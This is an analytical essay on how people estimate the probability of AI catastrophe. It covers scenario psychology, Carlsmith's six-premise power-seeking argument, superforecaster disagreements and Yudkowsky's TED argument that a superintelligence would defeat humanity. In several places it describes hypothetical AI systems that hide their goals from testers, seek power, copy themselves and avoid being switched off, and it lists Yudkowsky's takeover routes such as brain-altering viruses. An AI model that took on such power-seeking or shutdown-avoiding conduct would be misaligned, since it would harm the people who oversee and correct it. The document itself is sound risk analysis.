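Simply imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. In the study, published in 1978, people tended to think the victory they had imagined was more likely, even though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

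In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky proposed an explanation they called the simulation heuristic. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can play it out in their heads. In one of their examples, two travellers share a taxi, get stuck in traffic and reach the airport half an hour late for their separate flights. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone thinks the second man will be more upset, although both expected to miss their flights and did. It is easier to imagine him saving five minutes than the other man saving thirty.

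In a 1991 review of experiments on imagining and explaining, the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that imagining or explaining an outcome changes how people look at the problem. To explain why something would happen, a person has to assume temporarily that it does. While doing so, the person notices evidence that fits, reads unclear evidence as supporting it, and looks for more supporting evidence. Some of the resulting confidence remains after the person no longer needs the assumption. Asking the person to explain the opposite outcome can reduce that confidence.

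To judge the fifth step of a scenario, a listener has to assume the first four, and after an hour of this can easily forget that they were only assumptions. Writing down a probability for each step and multiplying them, as Carlsmith does, at least makes the final estimate reflect doubts about the earlier steps.

People can also underestimate the probability of something because it is hard to imagine. A bank robbery is easier to picture than a slow change in who makes decisions at thousands of companies. People who judge by what they can picture may therefore underestimate the gradual disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which no single event is vivid. A listener's failure to imagine a route to catastrophe is evidence against that route only if the listener would probably have thought of it had it existed.

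### What people leave out

The 1982 forecasters who gave the lower figure may have been the ones who made the larger mistake. Twelve years later, Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), offered a general account of why leaving the routes unstated lowers an estimate. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. Each description has a level of support, which is the strength of the evidence a person can find for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

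s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting a description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually raises its total support, because people think of cases they had overlooked or take the listed cases more seriously. Suppose a listener has one unit of support for "AI causes a catastrophe" and nine for "it doesn't". The judged probability is 1/10, or 10%. A speaker then describes a cyberattack, an engineered virus and a slow loss of control, and the listener finds one unit of support for each. The probability rises to 3/12, or 25%. Somebody else then lists ways to avoid a catastrophe, such as slow technical progress, safety methods that work and governments that step in. If this list triples the support for "it doesn't", from 9 to 27, the probability drops back to 3/30, or 10%.

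One of their experiments shows how strong the effect can be. Students estimated the percentage of American married couples with a given number of children. Each student was asked only about the number matching the last digit of their telephone number, so the question gave no hint that this number was common. The average estimates for zero, one, two and three children were each above 25% and added up to 145%, although the true percentages for all family sizes can total only 100%. Students overestimated the percentage for every number except zero. Their largest error was for two children, the most common family size, so a tendency to exaggerate very small probabilities can't fully explain the effect.

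The same figures show how much people neglect possibilities that a question doesn't mention. The four estimates averaged about 36%, which left about 64% for couples with any other number of children. But when other students judged the remaining three numbers one at a time, their estimates added up to about 109% on average. Similarly, a listener who has refuted the cyberattack and the virus, and then assigns a small probability to "some other way", may be giving it too little.

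A longer list doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. The students' answers for particular family sizes were too high, and a speaker who lists enough routes to catastrophe can also push a listener's estimate above any reasonable figure. Support theory describes the inconsistency but doesn't establish which description gives the right answer. It also implies that when people compare a claim with its opposite, the two probabilities add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that. So a researcher who gets an answer of 10% when asking about the probability of catastrophe might not get 90% when asking about the probability of avoiding it.

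### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock tested what happens when experts unpack the future themselves. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from specialists over almost 20 years. Style of thinking best separated good forecasters from bad ones. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock found that "foxes" made more accurate forecasts than "hedgehogs". Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. In a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that after a surprise foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs revised theirs only 19% as much.

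Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, so Tetlock put some of his experts through them. In one exercise, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, the experts considered whether Canada would break apart. They first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to about 100%, as they should. Then Tetlock divided the outcomes into detailed branches, with different combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness, and the experts gave each branch its own probability.

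The branches now added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes. In a 2006 Econlib article on the same chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. He also reports that the exercises, which included one on the Japanese economy, led experts to raise their probabilities for things that then didn't happen. A fox who knew Canada well could see how Quebec might leave, how the Maritime provinces would then be cut off, and how Alberta might look to the United States. In Tetlock's explanation, such vivid and plausible plots make it increasingly hard to keep the remaining possibilities in mind.

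Hedgehogs' totals were less inflated because their theories gave them a reason to dismiss the strange scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found something similar when experts thought about the past. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked questions to be settled were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. The same stubbornness made hedgehogs worse forecasters the rest of the time. A listener who is unmoved by a scenario may have found a real flaw in it, or may dismiss every future that a favourite theory doesn't allow, so the reaction is weak evidence about the scenario.

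The usual remedy is to make people adjust their numbers until they total 100%. Tetlock's experts did this, and it didn't restore their original judgement. Collins reports that the foxes' accuracy fell to about the level of the hedgehogs'. To see how this can happen, suppose an expert starts with a 10% chance that a country breaks up and a 90% chance that it survives. He then imagines four ways for it to break up and gives each 15%. He finds survival less interesting, so he divides it into only two versions and gives each 50%. The total is 160%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a 37.5% chance of a break-up, almost four times his first answer, though he has changed only the number of stories he told on each side.

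Forecasters can guard against this by comparing their total probability for the whole outcome before and after dividing it, and by putting as much effort into imagining undramatic outcomes as dramatic ones. Someone who lists ten routes to catastrophe should also try to list ten ways in which people notice the danger and respond. The aim is to keep the estimate from depending on the length of each list, which doesn't require giving both sides equal odds.

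In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic return to their earlier proposal for combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Convergence Analysis sees choosing which questions to forecast as one use of scenarios. If planners use scenarios only for this, forecasters don't have to treat a story's vividness as evidence for the answer.

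### A poll on arguments about AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a rough test with members of the American public, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. It surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

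Participants' initial estimates were fairly high (mean 24%, median 11%), and the arguments did little to change them. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer twice, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average rose by about 1.3%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents ranked lower, and an appeal to expert opinion ranked last. A reader of the post noticed that this last argument gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates, which was lower than many participants' initial estimates.

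In the opening round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered theirs had also said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Support theory would predict a reversal like this, since arguments make people think of ways things could go wrong, and counterarguments of ways they could go right. But 40 people is a very small sample, and the poll didn't test that explanation. The same reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but admitted this might just reverse the direction again.

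One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It appeared under the same heading as the others, about a threat to humanity, but said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. This makes the ratings hard to trust. One participant scored an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

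AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it did no careful analysis or error checking. The way people entered their answers also affected the results. They changed their estimates more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, and they gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges. An average change of 1.3% is small compared with these effects.

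The poll also compared short arguments only with one another, so it can't show whether a detailed story persuades people more than the bare claim behind it. A researcher could test this by giving one group the argument, a second group the same argument played out as a scenario, and a third group neither, then asking each person for a single estimate at the end. Half of each group could also read an equally detailed story in which people stop the disaster. If that story cancelled most of the scenario's effect, the effect probably came more from the scenario's vividness than from its content.

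## Carlsmith's six steps and the forecasters who tested them

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith breaks the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six together. He did this to make his doubts visible, since someone who gives only an overall probability may not say, or even know, which doubts went into it. Each premise covers many possible scenarios rather than a particular event, such as a bank fraud or the release of a virus, so it can be far more probable than any one scenario.

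### The six premises

All six steps concern the years up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would do for those plans. (65%)
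2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to use. (40%)
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
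6. This loss is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith gives the second premise only 80% because a collection of specialised tools might do the same work without any system that plans and understands its position. He found the third premise especially hard to judge. Developers do not directly control the goals that training produces, but he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, and a system that hides its goals has to fool people who are looking for hidden goals.

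The fourth premise requires that people failed to respond properly to the smaller accidents Carlsmith expects to come first. A trillion dollars in damage is more than the Chernobyl disaster cost, according to a figure he cites, and far less than covid-19 cost the United States. So the fourth premise could be true while the fifth was still a long way off, and he thinks people might start responding properly at that point.

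In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so it's unclear which premises he had changed his mind about. He had never put much weight on the exact figure, and reported that it moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. He also had doubts about the picture as a whole, because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such pictures are usually wrong. Another concern was that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

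### Changing one number

Because the six probabilities are multiplied together, doubling one doubles the result. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% gives about 10%, and lowering the fifth from 40% to 5% gives 0.6%. Someone who is certain the systems in the first premise will arrive can set that premise to 100% and get 8%, and someone who is also certain about the incentives gets about 10%.

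Small changes to the probabilities also matter if they all go in the same direction. Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points gives a total of 1.6%, and raising the first five by ten points gives 12%. When Carlsmith tried the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

With a range that wide, a single probability may not be the right thing to report. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, which probabilities often describe badly. Its example is a die that certainly has a star on one side and may have one on three others. 1/6 is a reasonable answer to someone who asks how confident to be of rolling a star, and 4/6 is a reasonable answer to someone who asks whether a star could come up. A decision-maker who hears only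 one of these figures lacks useful information. By the same reasoning, Carlsmith's 1% and 40% may be more useful than the 5% between them.

He also checked whether the number of premises affected his answer. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again came to about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the argument differently and includes a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. An extra claim like this need not lower the total. If the analyst used to count it as a doubt within another premise, that premise's probability should rise once the doubt is counted separately.

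The total is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems, or in which systems do harm without seeking power.

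### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave a total of 0.00002%, while Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave one above 77%. In 2023, again with Open Philanthropy's funding, the company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

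| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

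The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought it fairly likely that people would be able to build dangerous systems and have good reasons to use them, but very unlikely that this would end in catastrophe.

Their lowest figure is for the fifth premise, which covers everything that happens between an expensive disaster and the end of human control. People who ask "but how exactly?" usually have this premise in mind. A scenario could help here in a way it can't with the second premise, since few people need a story to believe that companies will want capable software.

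The gap on the sixth premise may reflect disagreement about how bad the outcome would be more than about what would happen. Someone who expects AI systems to run the world decently can accept that humans lose power permanently and still deny that the future has lost most of its value. Carlsmith thinks the hope that very intelligent systems will converge on good goals because those goals are right is a poor reason for optimism.

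The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2%, which is lower than their overall figure of 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a group's typical answers to six questions don't have to multiply to its typical overall answer. A few people who are pessimistic about every premise can raise the overall figure much more than they raise the figure for any one premise.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments didn't persuade him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions about distant decades, and he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. This is reasonable, but a critic could have the same doubt about Carlsmith, who has no record on such questions either.

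### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article that described six stages Trump would have to survive. A 50% chance of surviving each stage would give him a 1.6% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination the following year. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky calls Silver's article a clear instance of a mistake he had previously named the Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy.

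Part of the mistake is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver made this error when he considered whether Trump could collect enough delegates in the spring. Silver probably relied on the opinion of Trump he held in August, when he should have used the opinion he would hold after watching Trump survive the winter.

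People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on Yudkowsky's argument, notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A forecaster who had read about overconfidence might have given each step only 60%, for a product of 36%. In a six-step argument, the same reluctance can bring the product close to zero.

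Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. But the objection doesn't depend on that example, and Carlsmith discusses it himself. He states each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and he wrote the shorter version partly to check for this bias. It's still unclear whether he or the superforecasters really imagined the world that the earlier premises describe.

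This matters most for the fifth premise. By that stage, companies have deployed AI systems that sought power and caused more than $1 trillion of damage, and whatever people learned from smaller accidents didn't prevent it. A forecaster who pictures today's governments and companies responding to that disaster is assuming a more competent world than the one in the question. Carlsmith writes that things would look dire by then, and his 40% reflects that. The superforecasters' 5% is harder to reconcile with such a dire situation, unless they thought that a trillion-dollar disaster would finally get governments to act, or that even very capable systems would find it hard to overpower everyone.

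Good Judgment's survey included a question about the fallacy, so the superforecasters at least knew of the danger. Another pair of answers suggests it may have affected them anyway. They put the overall risk by 2070 at 1% and the first premise, that the systems become feasible, at 80%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of a little over 1% if the systems become feasible. Good Judgment also asked directly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across the board. If AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The fallacy would produce a gap in this direction, but so would the second question's extra 130 years.

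The objection has limits, because some outcomes do need several things to happen. Carlsmith points out that steps can be hidden in an argument with few premises or in a direct guess at the conclusion. Anyone who calls every low product a fallacy can reject any multiplication they dislike. It is more useful to ask which premises have been given too low a probability, and by how much. The six premises would have to average about 89% each to reach 50%, and about 98% to reach 90%. Someone who believes the total is that high should be prepared to defend figures like these one at a time, or to explain why the list of premises is wrong.

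### Soares and the many ways to fail

Soares thinks Carlsmith's list is backwards, because he believes most paths from here lead to ruin and few lead to survival. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), he complains that people take him to be predicting that humanity will reach catastrophe by a narrow path. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

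His list therefore contains three groups of things that have to go right. First, there has to be some use of AI that would prevent disaster, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have enough time to carry it out before competitors or governments interfere. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, and have to see every lethal difficulty far enough in advance. Third, the organisation has to care about the problem, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs, and keep its methods from leaking. Soares expects catastrophe if any of these fails and nothing makes up for it, so his argument treats catastrophe as disjunctive and survival as conjunctive.

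One reviewer of Carlsmith's report made a related complaint, that Carlsmith asks how humanity avoids a catastrophe rather than how it reaches a state in which catastrophe has become very unlikely. By Carlsmith's standard, a world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 only by luck counts as a success, even if it hasn't reached that state.

Soares had warned others about the multiple stage fallacy, and he saw that his own list is open to the same objection in reverse. If each of the three groups has a 46% chance of going right and they are independent, all three go right about 10% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 46%, and ruin is only slightly more likely than survival. These are not Soares's numbers, but he accepts the point, writing that listing more problems can never push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

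So his 90% depends less on the length of the list than on his low opinion of that competence. His main evidence is the American government's response to covid-19, when, he recalls, it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. This is some evidence about how governments handle a new danger, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies, and other people could point to dangers that governments have handled better.

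A long list can also leave out an assumption that every route shares. The commenter titotal noticed that Soares's argument needs an early rogue AI to defeat humanity, and that the list omits this step even though Soares in effect gives it a probability of almost 100%. titotal added that a system could do things its developers don't want without causing human extinction.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected people for science and few can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed 2,500 years of human study in about 72 hours. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough for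 an AI system to outperform humans at science and engineering. These are reasons to expect systems much better than people at intellectual work, although Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, and Bensinger himself calls it a strong hint rather than a proof. The claim that such systems could defeat every government and army needs a separate argument.

Carlsmith's premises show how much depends on that missing step. Most of the failures on Soares's list would make the third and fourth premises true. If Soares is completely right about those two, so that both go to 100%, and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the total rises from 5% to about 20%. With the superforecasters' 5% for the fifth premise, it is only about 2.5%. Listing more ways for a company to make a mistake would not raise either figure, because each leaves open what a misaligned system could do next. To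 get near 90%, Soares also needs it to be almost certain that the systems will be built and that they will win.

Additional routes to catastrophe raise the total probability if they don't depend on the doubtful premise. For example, if people voluntarily handed over their power one decision at a time, AI systems would not need to defeat them. But Carlsmith's report concerns power that humans lose unintentionally to misaligned systems, so a full list of outcomes would need a separate entry for voluntary handover.

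### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

People who disagree about a premise can try to argue it out. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded superforecasters and subject experts for sharing persuasive arguments. By the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI.

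The institute responded with a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction a chance below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers whom staff at Open Philanthropy or others in the field had recommended. Open Philanthropy paid for this study as well.

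Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern about AI and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They each tried to summarise the other's view, then looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

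The median concerned participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the small drop on the concerned side. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

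Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, though a few participants still felt misunderstood.

The definition of catastrophe explains only a small part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or almost no economy for a million years. Carlsmith also includes permanent disempowerment, which they would not count if people remained numerous and prosperous. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

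The institute chose these two groups because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how opinion divides among forecasters or AI researchers in general. With eleven people in each group, choosing a few different participants could have moved a median a long way.

### The search for a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 might change someone's mind about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. They turned 33 into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it happened.

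One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen.

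Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR had not found these abilities by 2030. If METR did find them, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all.

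Logic partly explains why the expected change is small. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, because that alone would bring the average above 0.1%. People with very low estimates can therefore be willing to change their minds and still expect not to.

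The answers to some questions would have moved the groups further apart. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, the concerned participants would become much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all, since they didn't trust those researchers' judgement.

The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments that AI systems will seek power, but said they would take notice if a system actually did so or if new lethal technology appeared. The concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI systems safe. Evidence that would matter a great deal to one group would therefore often not change the other's views. A story about an imaginary system would not give the sceptics either kind of evidence they wanted.

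### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Despite their different headline figures, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics didn't think that this would put AI in charge. They expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the systems widely. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

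At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being, whether through misuse, accident or misaligned systems. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

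The two groups differed mainly on timing. The concerned group put 35% on the years before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the rest of the millennium. The sceptics' medians were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is fair, but the groups' agreement covers a much broader range of harms than their dispute. For AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

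Several sceptics objected to the label. One said that a 1% risk would be high. Another said that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. People who disagree this much about the probability may still agree about what governments should do.

### Long chains and base rates

In the closing survey, three sceptics named the same main disagreement with the other side. They argued that humanity would die out by 2100 only if people built a superintelligence, it acquired hostile or indifferent goals, human controls failed, and it killed people living in very different places and conditions. They thought each step might be possible but the whole series was improbable. One of them, to whom Rosenberg and colleagues gave the alias Blake, suspected that people who spent their time playing out such scenarios had produced something reasonable on paper that would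 bear little relation to reality.

The concerned participants made the same argument in reverse. One of them, under the alias Teshi, called the two habits of thought default success and default failure. The sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while the concerned did the same with what would have to go right for it to survive, as Soares does. Each side reached a low probability for the outcome it had broken into steps.

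Multiplying probabilities can't decide between them, because a person has to choose which outcome to break into steps before multiplying. That choice depends on what the person expects to happen if nobody does anything special. The sceptics expected the world to carry on, because it usually changes slowly, new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors think, and humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years. Their base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, was close to zero. The concerned group compared AI with the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. On that base rate, a less intelligent species has poor prospects once a more intelligent one arrives.

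Both comparisons have weaknesses. Humanity has spent almost none of its long history alongside machines that could plan, so its survival is weak evidence about what such machines would do. The mammoth comparison leaves out the control people have over AI, since they design the systems, can test them before release and can stop making more. The two sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

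The sceptics' argument about long chains is strongest against a story that needs every one of its details. It is much weaker against Carlsmith's premises, which already allow for many routes and drew no major objection from the superforecasters until the fourth. The sceptics' point about the difficulty of killing everyone concerns only one step, so they could be right about it even if the rest of the chain were certain.

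### How the forecasts have fared

Neither group's estimate can be checked yet, and both are based on evidence that is now old. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, but the 20% and 0.12% estimates date from May 2023.

The participants' shorter-term forecasts, which are easier to check, have done badly. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned reference entry, says that a follow-up in September 2025 found the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then happened. The entry is a weak source for an exact figure, but on the Olympiad alone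 the superforecasters were wrong by about ten years on a thirteen-year forecast.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This should lower confidence in the argument that AI will be safe this century because progress takes time, which the sceptics of 2023 relied on a good deal. They put most of their probability of a bad outcome after 2100. If the systems they had in mind arrive decades earlier than they expected, some of that probability should move to before 2100.

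The error matters less for the premises on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most. The superforecasters gave the first premise 80%, and raising it to 100% would raise their overall estimate by only a quarter. That estimate was 1% mainly because they doubted that misaligned systems would do enormous damage and that the damage would grow until humanity permanently lost power, and a gold medal in mathematics is very little evidence about either.

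## Yudkowsky's claim that the outcome is predictable and the route is not

In a six-minute talk at the TED conference in April 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a company would sooner or later build an AI system smarter than humanity, that the system would not want anything people value, and that it would kill everyone. Afterwards Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised much the same doubt that kept the superforecasters' estimates low. He said that to destroy humanity, an AI system would have to break out and start commanding resources in the real world. Yudkowsky had said he couldn't predict how that would happen, but Anderson asked him to "just paint one or two possibilities".

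Yudkowsky first explained why this was hard. In the talk, which a forum user posted as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he had compared humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He can't predict Stockfish's moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does, but he can predict that it will win. He now added that if someone sent the design for an air conditioner back to the 11th century, people might manage to build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure.

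Then he offered some possibilities. The system might be extremely persuasive, or it might design a virus that gives people a cold and alters their brains to make them easier to persuade. It might build artificial life, and after that tiny machines made of tougher material than living cells. He warned that the further he went, the harder he would be to follow. Anderson took him to mean that his real guess was more devious than any of these.

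Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. A weak player can't predict a much stronger player's moves but can predict the result.
2. A superintelligence would be a much stronger player than humanity.
3. So if the two came into conflict, humanity would lose, and people can know this without knowing how.

As in the air conditioner example, some of the winning moves may also depend on facts nobody has discovered yet. If the argument works, it supports Carlsmith's fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power, without relying on a scenario whose details would each make it less probable.

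### What makes the chess prediction reliable

Most chess organisations use the Elo system, which rates players from their results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. That is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and 0.99 for a lead of 800. Stockfish is so far ahead of an ordinary club player that someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could predict the result from the formula. The prediction is reliable because the rules never change and the players' long records measure the gap in skill.

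The gap in skill is the part of the chess analogy that best fits AI and humanity, because a superintelligence is by definition far more capable than people. But a chess rating is based on games of chess, whereas no one has measured anybody's skill at defeating humanity, and there is no record of such contests. The closest precedent is the fate of the mammoths, but they didn't design humans the way people design AI.

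Chess differs most from a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence in its rules, which give both sides equal forces, whereas humanity would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the switches on the computers. Greater skill can make up for some handicaps but not all. A grandmaster can give a beginner a queen and still win, but will usually lose after giving one to another grandmaster. In some games, extra skill makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where a careful ten-year-old can draw against anyone. War, science and politics leave far more room for skill than that, so chess, which Yudkowsky chose, is the better comparison, but it doesn't show how large a handicap a superintelligence could overcome.

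Yudkowsky also says that humanity has to succeed on the "first critical try", because a system clever enough to be dangerous will differ from the ones before it, and nobody would survive to learn from a failure. An AI system that tried to take over and failed might not get a second attempt either, whereas Stockfish's developers test each change over thousands of games. The system could rehearse parts of its plan, such as hacking or persuasion, but not the whole conflict.

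A chess player also knows that the opponent wants to win. Anderson next asked why an AI system, which has no envy or anger, would want to harm people. Yudkowsky replied that training could easily produce a goal that is never satisfied, so the system could always use more material. It might then kill everyone as a side effect, or to stop people from building a rival. This may be right, but it is a separate argument about goals that the chess comparison doesn't support.

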